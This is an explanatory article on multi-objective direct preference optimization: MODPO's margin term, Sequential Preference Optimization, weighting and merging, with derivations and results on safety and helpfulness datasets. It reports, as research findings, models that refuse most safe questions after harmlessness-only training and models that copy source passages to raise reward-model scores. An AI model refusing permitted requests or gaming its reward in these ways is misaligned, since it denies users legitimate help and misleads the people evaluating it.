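# Multi-objective variants of direct preference optimization: MODPO, Sequential Preference Optimization and reweighting

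## Background: preference training with one objective and with several

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to favour the answers people prefer, using their choices between pairs of responses. Developers usually do this last, after training the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text and then fine-tuning it on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning was the usual method for this last step when *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler one.

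Direct preference optimization (DPO) assumes a single standard of "better". Many developers want at least two, typically helpfulness and harmlessness, which can rank the same pair of responses differently. Several methods extend the original DPO loss to handle this. Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO) adds a margin term to the loss. Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO) trains on one objective after another, with a constraint that protects the earlier ones. A looser group of methods reweights losses, pairs or gradients.

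### One objective: the DPO loss

The training data are preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt x and two responses: y_w, which the labeller preferred, and y_l, which the labeller rejected (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how they relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability of preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards:

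P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Only the difference in rewards matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, a fact that DPO uses.

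Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the model in two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then train the language model π to

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the language model could drift into text that the reward model scores very inaccurately, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

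DPO aims at the same optimum with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation takes three steps. The first uses a known exact solution to the objective:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model's probabilities are the reference model's, each scaled up or down according to the reward. If β is 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 2.7. The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which would take far too much computation for text.

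The second step takes logarithms and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The third puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β · log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction. What remains, with π_θ for the model in training, is β times the log-ratio gap:

d = log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

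The gap d measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does, in log probability. The DPO loss on one pair is then simply

L_DPO = −log σ(βd)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The quantity β · log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward: the reward that the language model itself encodes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form costs no generality, under mild assumptions, since every reward function has an equivalent of this shape that differs only by a term depending on the prompt.

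At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so d is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The gradient of the loss with respect to d has size β · σ(−βd). This is half of β at the start, close to β if the model strongly favours the rejected response, and close to zero once it clearly favours the preferred one. With β at 0.1 and d at 30, the gradient is about a tenth of its starting size. According to the same paper, a version of the loss without this fading can make the model degenerate. Because the loss depends only on d, it can decrease even when the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor.

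The DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that DPO also uses less memory than RLHF, because it needs two models in memory instead of four. The survey also reports that DPO overfits to the pairs it trains on, which makes it sensitive to wrong labels and weaker on unfamiliar prompts.

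### Several objectives

This loss does not record which standard the labeller applied. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, whose name refers to two standards. Each of its about 170,000 conversations ends in a pair of responses with one preference label.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A user asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. If helpfulness means how well the response addresses the prompt, an accurate, step-by-step answer is more helpful than a refusal, but it is also far more harmful. A labeller who must give one verdict has to decide how to weigh the two, and the dataset keeps only the verdict. With two separate labels, whoever trains the model can choose the weighting later.

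A pair that two objectives rank in opposite order, like this one, is a conflict pair, and a dataset's conflict rate is the share of its pairs that conflict. With more than two objectives, *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as conflicting if any two of its labels differ. Measured rates vary widely between datasets. On a conflict pair, DPO for one objective pushes d up and DPO for the other pushes it down.

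The standard way to combine objectives is a weighted sum of rewards,

R(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Suppose the recipe scores 3 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, and a flat refusal scores 0 and 2. The recipe has the higher weighted sum if helpfulness gets more than two thirds of the weight, and the refusal does if it gets less. A third response, which withholds the recipe but explains the health risks and where to find treatment, might score 1 and 2. It matches the refusal on harmlessness and beats it on helpfulness, so no weighting puts the refusal ahead of it. The recipe then has the highest sum only if helpfulness gets more than three quarters of the weight.

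The same comparison applies to whole models, scored by their average reward on each objective. The Pareto front is the set of models for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Nobody knows the true front for a real language model, since better data or a better algorithm might always move it, as Rame, Couairon and colleagues acknowledge in *Rewarded soups* (2023). Researchers therefore train models at several weightings, plot their scores, and check whether one method's curve lies outside another's. A "front" in a results plot is such a curve, so better models may still exist.

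A weighted sum assumes that preferences combine linearly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), who introduced MODPO in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, acknowledge that real preferences may not. For instance, someone who wants the most helpful model that meets a fixed minimum level of harmlessness is asking for a constraint, which a weight expresses only indirectly.

Researchers have tried keeping reinforcement learning and giving it several reward models, but this takes a lot of compute. Each weighting needs its own training run, and small changes in the weights can produce large changes in the resulting model, so a usable front takes many runs at closely spaced weights. Zhou and colleagues argue that conflicting objectives also worsen the instability that RLHF already has. They measured 13.8 GPU hours per language model for multi-objective RLHF on a safety task, against 4.0 for MODPO,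 and 34.0 against 9.4 on a task with long answers. Those figures come from MODPO's own developers, though one would expect a gap of this kind from dropping the reinforcement learning loop. The disadvantage is that DPO in its standard form learns only from the pairs already in the dataset, while RLHF generates new responses as it trains.

Rame and colleagues had found a reinforcement learning method that needed less compute. They trained one model per objective from a shared starting model, then averaged the models' parameters in whatever proportions the user wanted. On two summarisation tasks, the averaged models performed close to the full grid of runs, slightly worse on one and slightly better on the other.

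Two simple methods apply these ideas to DPO, and papers on multi-objective training use them as baselines. DPO loss weighting trains one model on the preference pairs for all objectives at once, multiplying each objective's DPO loss by its weight. Every new weighting requires a new training run. DPO soups trains one model per objective with DPO, then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the objective weights. Changing these weights later only requires averaging the parameters again.

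### The datasets

Most of the experiments draw on five datasets, and who labelled them affects what the results can mean.

For BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, more than 70 college-educated crowdworkers first marked each response to a provocative prompt as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the harmlessness ranking had to place every safe response above every unsafe one. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, and about 55% of those labelled in the larger release were unsafe. Labellers agreed with one another on 62% of helpfulness preferences and 61% of harmlessness preferences, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, so each label is a noisy training signal.

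*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up dataset, which combines the work of at least 28 human annotators with AI labelling. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) identifies the AI as GPT-4. The dataset covers the same two objectives and extends the list of harms to 19. It also includes a single overall preference alongside the separate labels, so training with each can be compared. The largest gap in harmlessness was for the model built on Llama 3, where training with separate labels gave a 92.5% win rate over the untrained version and training with the single label gave 86.8%. But the two runs also used different algorithms, and only the one with separate labels included an explicit safety constraint, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization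 via Mutual Information* (2026) still tests safety on a 10,000-sample version of the dataset, with Alpaca-7B as the base model.

For *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia had about 200 annotators in the United States score responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not on harm. The annotators rated each response on its own, so building preference pairs requires comparing scores and deciding how to handle ties. Anyone using the scores may also have to choose whether higher is better. Verbosity, for example, measures how much detail a response contains, and whether more detail is better depends on the use.

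The successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), kept the five attributes but raised the number of annotators to about 1,000, with at least three per response instead of one. The dataset is smaller, with 10,681 prompts and two responses to each, but much cleaner. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first round of collection to 0.79 in the final data. Agreement on complexity and coherence also rose, but only to 0.43. Correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94, so they are nearly the same objective. Verbosity and helpfulness correlate at only 0.06, which leaves far more room for conflict.

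For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 instructions, took four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The HelpSteer team objected to this kind of labelling, arguing that GPT-4's biases as an annotator are unclear and that nobody had checked its scores against human ones. There is some evidence that the scores match human preferences, since a reward model trained on them alone picked the response that humans preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. But that test used the mean of the four scores, so it does not show how well GPT-4 tells one objective from another.

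## The margin term in MODPO

MODPO trains a language model on the preference pairs of one objective and accounts for the other objectives through a number in the loss for each pair, called the margin term. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained the language model on helpfulness pairs and a reward model on harmlessness pairs. The reward model scored both responses in each helpfulness pair, and the difference between the two scores was used as the margin term.

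The algorithm has two stages:

1. Train a reward model for each objective except one, on that objective's own data. Developers can skip this stage if suitable reward models are already public.
2. Choose a set of weights. For each weight, start from the reference model and train a language model on the remaining objective's pairs, with the margin in the loss.

The first stage runs only once, so each additional weight takes about as much compute as another DPO run. In code, the second stage differs from DPO by two lines, one that computes the weighted margin and one that subtracts it and divides by the weight.

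The reward model from the first stage can itself be a language model trained with DPO, since such a model encodes an implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues did this for harmlessness. This also gave them one point on the Pareto front without further training, because a model trained with DPO on harmlessness alone is already the right model for someone who puts all the weight on harmlessness.

### Deriving the loss

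Let r₁ be the reward for the objective whose pairs the language model trains on, with weight w, and let r₂ be the reward for the other objective, with weight 1 − w. (On its own, w always means this weight. In y_w it still stands for "win".) The goal is the best model for the weighted sum

R(x, y) = w · r₁(x, y) + (1 − w) · r₂(x, y)

under the usual KL penalty. The exact solution that DPO relies on holds for any reward, including this one, so the best model π* satisfies

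R(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

DPO would now put R into the Bradley-Terry model. That doesn't work here, because nobody has labelled any pairs according to R. The labels follow r₁ alone:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r₁(x, y_w) − r₁(x, y_l))

MODPO therefore adds a step, which is to solve the weighted sum for r₁:

r₁(x, y) = [R(x, y) − (1 − w) · r₂(x, y)] / w

Replacing R with its expression in terms of π*, and subtracting the result for y_l from the result for y_w, cancels Z(x) just as in DPO. Write m for the difference on the other objective, r₂(x, y_w) − r₂(x, y_l), and d for the log-ratio gap of the model in training. The loss on one pair is then

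L_MODPO = −log σ( [βd − (1 − w) · m] / w )

In practice, m is computed with the trained reward model because the true r₂ is unknown. With more than two objectives, (1 − w) · m becomes a sum with one term per additional objective, each multiplied by its own weight.

The first quantity in the brackets, βd, is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. It has the same form as in DPO, where it estimates the gap on the labelled objective, but in MODPO it estimates the gap on the weighted sum, because the finished model should be optimal for that sum.

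The term (1 − w) · m is the part of this gap that comes from the other objective. Subtracting it leaves the part due to the labelled objective, which is the only part that can be checked against the labels. If the preferred response is also more harmless, m is positive, and d has to be larger to fit the same label. If the preferred response is more harmful, m is negative, and a smaller or even negative d is enough.

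Subtracting the margin leaves w times the helpfulness gap. Dividing by w recovers the gap itself, which the Bradley-Terry model requires. At w = 1 the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO. As w approaches zero, dividing by it makes the gradients large, and at w = 0 the loss is undefined.

### A worked example

Suppose the preferred response in a helpfulness pair is 2 points more helpful than the rejected one but 3 points less harmless, and β is 0.1. The combined gap is 2w − 3(1 − w), and the optimal model's value of d is this gap divided by β.

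| Weight on helpfulness (w) | Combined gap | Target d | Response that gains probability relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2.0 | 20 | the more helpful one |
| 0.7 | +0.5 | 5 | the more helpful one |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 0.4 | −1.0 | −10 | the more harmless one |

At w = 0.7, the odds of the helpful response against the harmless one are about 150 times their value in the reference model, and at w = 0.4 they are about 1/22,000 of that value. The pair has the same label in both runs, so at w = 0.4 the model learns to favour the response the dataset marks as rejected.

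Substituting the targets into the loss shows why a classification loss can reach them. At w = 0.7 the expression inside the sigmoid is (0.5 + 0.9) / 0.7 = 2, and at w = 0.4 it is (−1.0 + 1.8) / 0.4 = 2. Both equal the helpfulness gap, which corresponds to an 88% chance that a labeller prefers the first response. The two models therefore predict the helpfulness labels equally well and differ only in how they would answer.

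If labellers compared these two responses repeatedly, about 12% of the labels would go the other way, and the average loss over all the labels would be lowest when d equals the target. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and the loss on a single label keeps falling as d grows past the target. Like DPO, MODPO therefore relies on similar pairs elsewhere in the data to limit d.

### What the guarantee covers

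Zhou and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns the form of the loss. Take any β above zero and any fixed function g(x, y). The proposition states that every reward function is equivalent to one of the form

β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − g(x, y)

for some model π, where two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The proof is short. Add g to the reward r and take the optimal model for the sum r + g. DPO's identity expresses r + g as β times that model's log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting g from both sides gives the required form. MODPO is the case in which β/w takes the place of β, and g is (1 − w) · r₂ / w.

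Adding a margin does not rule out any possible pattern of preferences. With enough data, a flexible enough model and correct margins, minimising the loss gives exactly the model that is optimal under multi-objective RLHF with the same objective weights.

The condition that the margins are correct matters most in practice. If the reward model's estimate of r₂ is wrong, the same algebra gives the optimal model for a sum that uses the estimate instead of the true r₂. An error in the margin shifts the target d by (1 − w)/β times the error, so at w = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a margin that is off by 1 moves d by 8.

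The scale of the margin also matters, because doubling every score from the harmlessness model has the same effect on the balance as doubling its weight. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of rewards learned from preference labels, since a gap of 1 always corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A rule-based reward can have any scale, so w = 0.5 may not balance the objectives equally.

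MODPO also assumes that at least one objective has preference pairs. If they all come as scores or rules, Zhou and colleagues create a dummy dataset by sampling pairs of responses from the reference model and labelling them at random. Random labels imply the same reward for every response to a prompt, so the dummy objective doesn't affect which model is best. All the real objectives enter through the margin, and the loss becomes −log σ(βd − M), where M is the gap on the whole weighted sum. Because the labels are random, the average loss is lowest when βd equals M. In the worked example at w = 0.7, M is 0.5 and the target d is again 5. The same method works for a single objective with any reward function, and it fits the model's implicit reward differences to the given ones.

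### The original experiments

The 2023 experiments used models with 7 billion parameters. In the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, using helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

They first ran a synthetic version. Two reward models trained on the full BeaverTails data relabelled the pairs and later scored the finished models, so the same reward models supplied both the labels and the evaluation. MODPO's front was at least as good as multi-objective RLHF's. It did better on helpfulness, though slightly worse on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it just by refusing to answer. With β at 0.1, MODPO's models had moved no further from the reference model than the RLHF models had. With β at 0.5, MODPO's advantage was larger, but its models had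 also moved somewhat further.

In the same synthetic setting, MODPO beat DPO soups and DPO loss weighting at both values of β. Zhou and colleagues suggest that loss weighting did worse partly because it learns two objectives at once from two noisy sets of labels, whereas MODPO learns them one at a time.

A second comparison used the human labels and tested MODPO only against RLHF. GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, because rating answers to provocative prompts for helpfulness went against GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again had the better Pareto front. The evidence that it beats the simpler DPO methods therefore comes only from the synthetic labels, which are cleaner than human ones.

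The second task was long-form question answering, in which a model answers from a passage of Wikipedia. The dataset, QA-Feedback, contains human preferences between answers and marks three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive text, wrong or unverifiable facts, and missing information. Zhou and colleagues trained on the preference pairs and used public reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness as margins, one at a time. MODPO beat RLHF with each of the three, most clearly with relevance and factuality. Those two reward models give each sub-sentence +1 or −1, and Zhou and colleagues think these coarse rewards made RLHF's gradients noisier.

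This second test is weaker because the reward models that supplied the margins also scored the results, and a model can raise such a score without giving better answers. At low values of w, where factuality or completeness had most of the weight, some models learned to copy passages from the source text, which is some evidence that this happened.

Copying also affected the test with three objectives. Zhou and colleagues first combined relevance, factuality and completeness, using the dummy dataset. Because copying a passage satisfies both factuality and completeness, they worried that the task effectively had only two objectives, so they ran it again with overall preference in place of completeness. MODPO's front was ahead of RLHF's in both tests.

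They also compared three designs, which differed in which objective supplied the margin and in whether the margin model was a DPO-trained language model or a conventional reward model. None was clearly best.

The compute saved on each model adds up over a whole front. At the rates Zhou and colleagues measured, training six safety models takes about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with RLHF.

Zhou and colleagues list three limitations besides the assumption that preferences combine linearly: they used only automatic evaluation, tested no more than three objectives, and did not try harder tasks such as multi-turn dialogue or mathematics.

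### Later comparisons

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the same family of methods on answers to patients' questions. Empathy was the main objective, and safety supplied the margin. A language model playing 50 different patients judged answers to 600 questions, and each method's score is its average win rate against all the others.

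DPO on empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but only 47.8% on safety. MODPO won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. Joint-loss DPO, the study's counterpart to DPO loss weighting, won 70.8% and 62.7%, and DPO soups won 52.5% and 58.4%. MODPO therefore beat joint-loss training by about 7 points on empathy and matched it on safety. This agrees with the original result, though the advantage over adding the losses is modest.

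In the same study, MODPO's lead on safety shrank as objectives were added. With only empathy and safety as objectives, MODPO beat the untrained model on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%. With four or five therapeutic criteria plus safety, the lead fell to a few points and was no longer statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training signal being spread over more objectives. One would expect this from a weighted sum, because the weights add up to one and each new objective leaves less weight for the others.

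MODPO's lead over loss weighting seems to depend on the setup. In *HyperDPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues tested MODPO on a web-search ranking task with five objectives, and its front was worse than those of loss weighting and soups. They also failed to get competitive results from it on language models, possibly because it conflicted with the prompt-tuning technique they used for every method. I would not put much weight on the ranking result alone, because they were proposing a rival method and ranking is quite different from dialogue.

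### Can a weighted sum reach the whole front?

A common objection to weighted sums is that they miss parts of the Pareto front. Suppose that only three models exist, with average helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is on the front, since neither of the others beats it on both objectives. But no weighting selects it, because with weights that sum to 1 it always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. The front dents inward at the third model, which makes it non-convex. Ren and colleagues note that a weighted sum can recover the complete front when it is convex.

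For language models, the objection is weaker than it first appears. The argument for this follows from the definitions alone, and no experiment described here tests it. A model's expected reward on objective i is

J_i(π) = average over prompts x of Σ_y π(y | x) · r_i(x, y)

Expected reward is linear in the probabilities π(y | x). Given any two models, a third could flip a fair coin before each answer and respond as the first model on heads and as the second on tails. Its expected rewards would lie exactly halfway between theirs. For example, mixing models with expected rewards (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Changing the coin's bias gives any other point on the line between them. The attainable set over all possible models is therefore convex, so its front has no dents.

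This conclusion still holds with the KL penalty. KL divergence is a convex function of the model's probabilities, so the mixture's divergence from the reference model is at most the average of the two original models' divergences. Every best trade-off between the two rewards and the divergence is therefore optimal for some w and β, although reaching all of them may require varying both.

The objection does apply to the models developers actually train. A network with a fixed number of parameters may have no parameter setting that reproduces the coin flip, and training may fail to find one that exists. DPO soups average two models' parameters, which is not the same as averaging their probabilities. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, also rules out a coin flip on any single prompt. Measured fronts can have dents for all these reasons, and MODPO's guarantee does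 not rule them out, since it too assumes a sufficiently flexible model and successful training.

A mixture also may not be worth having. A model that gives out the methamphetamine recipe half the time and refuses the other half may have an acceptable average on both objectives, but few developers would release it.

### What a chosen weight delivers

MODPO needs one training run per weight. Ren and colleagues avoid this by feeding the weights to the model as an extra input, so one run covers the whole range. On Alpaca-7B, an 11-point front took them about 2.4 hours, compared with 26 hours for loss weighting, and the two fronts were almost equal in quality.

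Another option is to train MODPO at a few weights and reuse those models for the weights in between. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested how well this works in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*. They trained Alpaca-7B on a 10,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF at six weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and trained five more models directly at the weights in between for comparison. A reward model scored helpfulness, and a cost model scored harm.

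| Weight on helpfulness (w) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harm (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −2.24 | −2.37 |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 |
| 1.0 | 8.48 | 13.20 |

Both scores rise consistently with w across the original six weights, so the weight steers the model. The increases are uneven, though, since raising w from 0 to 0.2 adds about 4.5 points of harm, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 adds about 1.4.

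Among the models in between, those at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 each score worse on both measures than a model at a neighbouring weight. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 to gain some helpfulness, for example, would have produced a less helpful and more harmful model. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model with only one random seed, so it is impossible to tell how much of this is variation between runs.

They compared two ways of reusing the six models. Nearest-model selection takes the trained model whose weight is closest to the target. Parameter merging averages the LoRA adapters of the two neighbouring models, which are the small sets of added parameters that training had changed. They measured the average absolute difference in score from the directly trained model, across both scores and four of the five targets. Merging came closer, with a gap of 1.14 against 1.69 for selection. With only three trained models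 to select from, the gap grew to 2.40.

All of merging's advantage came from the harm score, where its gap was 1.18 against 2.32 for selection. On helpfulness, selection was slightly closer, at 1.06 against 1.11. The tie-breaking rule also affected the result. Every target lay exactly midway between two trained weights, and ties always went to the lower one. For the target of 0.1, that meant using the model with no weight on helpfulness. By my calculation from the scores in the table, always using the upper weight would have cut selection's gap to about 1.44.

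Every merged model scored between its two neighbours, so merging could not match the direct models at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, each of which fell outside its neighbours' range on at least one score. This is hardly a failure, since each of those direct models had a neighbour that beat it on both scores. A developer with the six models probably loses little by merging, but should still measure the result. Tsoi and Dönmez reach a similar view, describing the weight as a real control but "not a promise".

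### Reversing the margin and dropping the division

The sign of the margin determines which direction counts as better on the second objective. Reversing it is useful for an attribute such as verbosity, where some users want more and others less. Replacing m with −m rewards the shorter response instead of the longer one, without a new reward model. Tsoi and Dönmez tried both signs on HelpSteer with Llama-2-7B, where the reference model's answers averaged 202 words. At w = 0.1, with most of the weight on verbosity, answers averaged 528 words with m and 41 with −m. At w = 0.8, the averages were 597 and 217.

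Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) used MODPO on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*. They trained on helpfulness pairs with a weight w of 0.01, while safety supplied the margin with a weight of 0.99. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies everything inside the sigmoid by 100, and their first runs had very large gradients. They removed the division, which stabilised training.

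It also changed the objective. Without the division, the optimal model satisfies

βd = r₁ gap + (1 − w) · m

so the trained-on objective now has an effective weight of 1 instead of w. The intended balance of 1 to 99 in favour of safety becomes roughly 1 to 1. For the pair in the worked example, with gaps of +2 and −3, the combined gap goes from −2.95 to −0.97. The model still favours the safer response, but much less strongly.

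The formula that Saha and colleagues print also differs from the original loss in that β multiplies the margin as well as d. If their code matches the formula and β is 0.1, the margin's effective weight falls to about 0.1, and the combined gap for the same pair becomes +1.70. The model would favour the more harmful response, despite a nominal safety weight of 99%.

Their models became 41.2% safer on average on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, compared with versions whose safety training they had first removed. But their pipeline also generated its own attack prompts and training pairs, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the altered loss.

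Two methods avoid the large gradients while keeping the intended weights. The first is to swap the objectives' roles by training on safety pairs and using helpfulness for the margin, so that w is 0.99 and dividing by it has little effect. The second is to use the dummy dataset, which involves no division by a small weight. Saha and colleagues could have used either method because they had automatic scores for both objectives.

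## Sequential Preference Optimization and the loss of earlier alignment

MODPO trains the language model on only one objective's preference pairs. A more obvious approach is to run DPO on each objective's pairs in turn, but later training can undo what earlier training achieved. In *Sequential Preference Optimization*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. After one pass through the harmlessness pairs, the model refused to answer 62.5% of a set of safe questions.

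The second round of plain sequential DPO, which Lou and colleagues call S-DPO, uses only harmlessness labels, and a refusal is almost always harmless. The loss in that round doesn't penalize refusals for being unhelpful, so the model can learn to refuse far more often than intended.

SPO adds a term to the loss from the second round onwards to protect the earlier objectives. It needs no separate reward models, because the models from earlier rounds encode implicit rewards. Lou and colleagues also argue that each SPO round is easier than MODPO's single round, because it handles one objective instead of balancing them all.

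### The constrained problem

Let π₀ be the supervised fine-tuned model, and let π₁, π₂ and so on be the models after each round. Round n starts from πₙ₋₁ and trains on the pairs for objective n, whose reward is Rₙ. Lou and colleagues define the goal of the round as a constrained problem:

maximise: average Rₙ(x, y) over responses from πₙ

subject to: KL(πₙ ‖ πₙ₋₁) ≤ H₀, and average Rᵢ(x, y) ≥ Hᵢ for every earlier objective i

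The limit H₀ keeps the new model close to the previous one, and each threshold Hᵢ sets a minimum for an earlier reward. If training covers harmlessness first and helpfulness second, this form can directly require a minimum level of harmlessness, unlike a weighted sum. The first round has no earlier rewards to protect, so it is ordinary DPO.

### The loss for two rounds

Lagrange multipliers turn each constraint into a term in the objective. With β as the multiplier for the KL limit and α for the floor under R₁, the second round becomes

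maximise: average [R₂(x, y) + α · R₁(x, y)] − β · KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)

This is the RLHF objective again, with R₂ + αR₁ as the reward and π₁ as the reference model. DPO's exact solution therefore applies, with a partition function Z₂(x). Rearranging it for R₂, the only reward that this round's labels follow, gives

R₂(x, y) = β · log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] − α · R₁(x, y) + β · log Z₂(x)

The first round supplies R₁. If π₁ is the optimal model for R₁, then R₁ equals β · log[π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting both expressions into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the prompt terms and gives the loss on one pair:

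L_SPO = −log σ(βd₂ − αβd₁)

Here d₂ is the log-ratio gap of the model in training, measured against π₁, and d₁ is the gap of π₁, measured against π₀. In both, y_w is the response labeled better on the second objective. Because π₀ and π₁ are frozen, d₁ is fixed for each pair, and αβd₁ is an offset inside the sigmoid, much like MODPO's margin.

d₁ is positive if the first round also taught the model to favour y_w, and usually negative if the two objectives conflict on the pair. The gradient with respect to d₂ has size β · σ(αβd₁ − βd₂), which increases with d₁, so the model learns somewhat more slowly from pairs on which the objectives conflict and somewhat faster from pairs on which they agree. With α and β both at 0.1 and d₁ at −20, the gradient at the start of the round is 0.45β, compared with 0.5β in plain sequential DPO.

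The offset takes little extra computation if every round uses the same pairs. The first round already computes each response's log-probability under π₀, and the second has to compute it under π₁ anyway. Lou and colleagues suggest storing these log-probabilities and reusing them in later rounds.

The derivation assumes that π₁ is exactly optimal for R₁. In practice, d₁ only estimates the difference on the first objective, with errors from the first round's training. The estimate is probably worse when the second objective's pairs come from another dataset, with prompts that the first round never covered. PKU-SafeRLHF avoids this problem because each of its pairs has a label for each objective.

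### What the objectives weigh after n rounds

For later rounds, Lou and colleagues give each earlier objective its own multiplier. In the simplest case, every multiplier equals the same α, and the optimal model for round n satisfies, apart from terms that depend only on the prompt,

Rₙ(x, y) = β · log[πₙ(y | x) / πₙ₋₁(y | x)] − α · [R₁(x, y) + … + Rₙ₋₁(x, y)]

The loss needs this in terms of model probabilities. Replacing every earlier reward with its own expression gives

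Rₙ(x, y) = β · log[πₙ(y | x) / πₙ₋₁(y | x)] − β · Σ α(1 − α)^(i−1) · log[πₙ₋ᵢ(y | x) / πₙ₋ᵢ₋₁(y | x)]

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n − 1. For the third round this is

R₃ = β · log[π₃ / π₂] − αβ · log[π₂ / π₁] − α(1 − α)β · log[π₁ / π₀]

The factor (1 − α) arises because the expression for R₂ already contains −αR₁. Subtracting αR₂ therefore adds back α²R₁, which leaves −α(1 − α)R₁ in total. The loss is the negative log-sigmoid of the difference in Rₙ between the two responses. Lou and colleagues' n-round formula omits the logarithm, but their two-round formula includes it, so the omission is probably a misprint.

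At α = 0.1, the coefficients in the fourth round are 0.1 for the most recent change to the model, 0.09 for the one before and 0.081 for the oldest. The oldest objective ends up with the most weight, even though its coefficient is the smallest. This follows from the equations above, although Lou and colleagues do not give the total weights.

Rearranging the condition for round k gives the change that this round makes to the model:

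β · log[π_k / π_k₋₁] = R_k + α · (R₁ + … + R_k₋₁)

Adding up these changes from round 1 to round n cancels all the intermediate models on the left and leaves β · log[πₙ / π₀]. On the right, objective i appears with weight 1 in its own round and with weight α in each of the n − i rounds after it. The result is

β · log[πₙ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = Σ [1 + α(n − i)] · Rᵢ(x, y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

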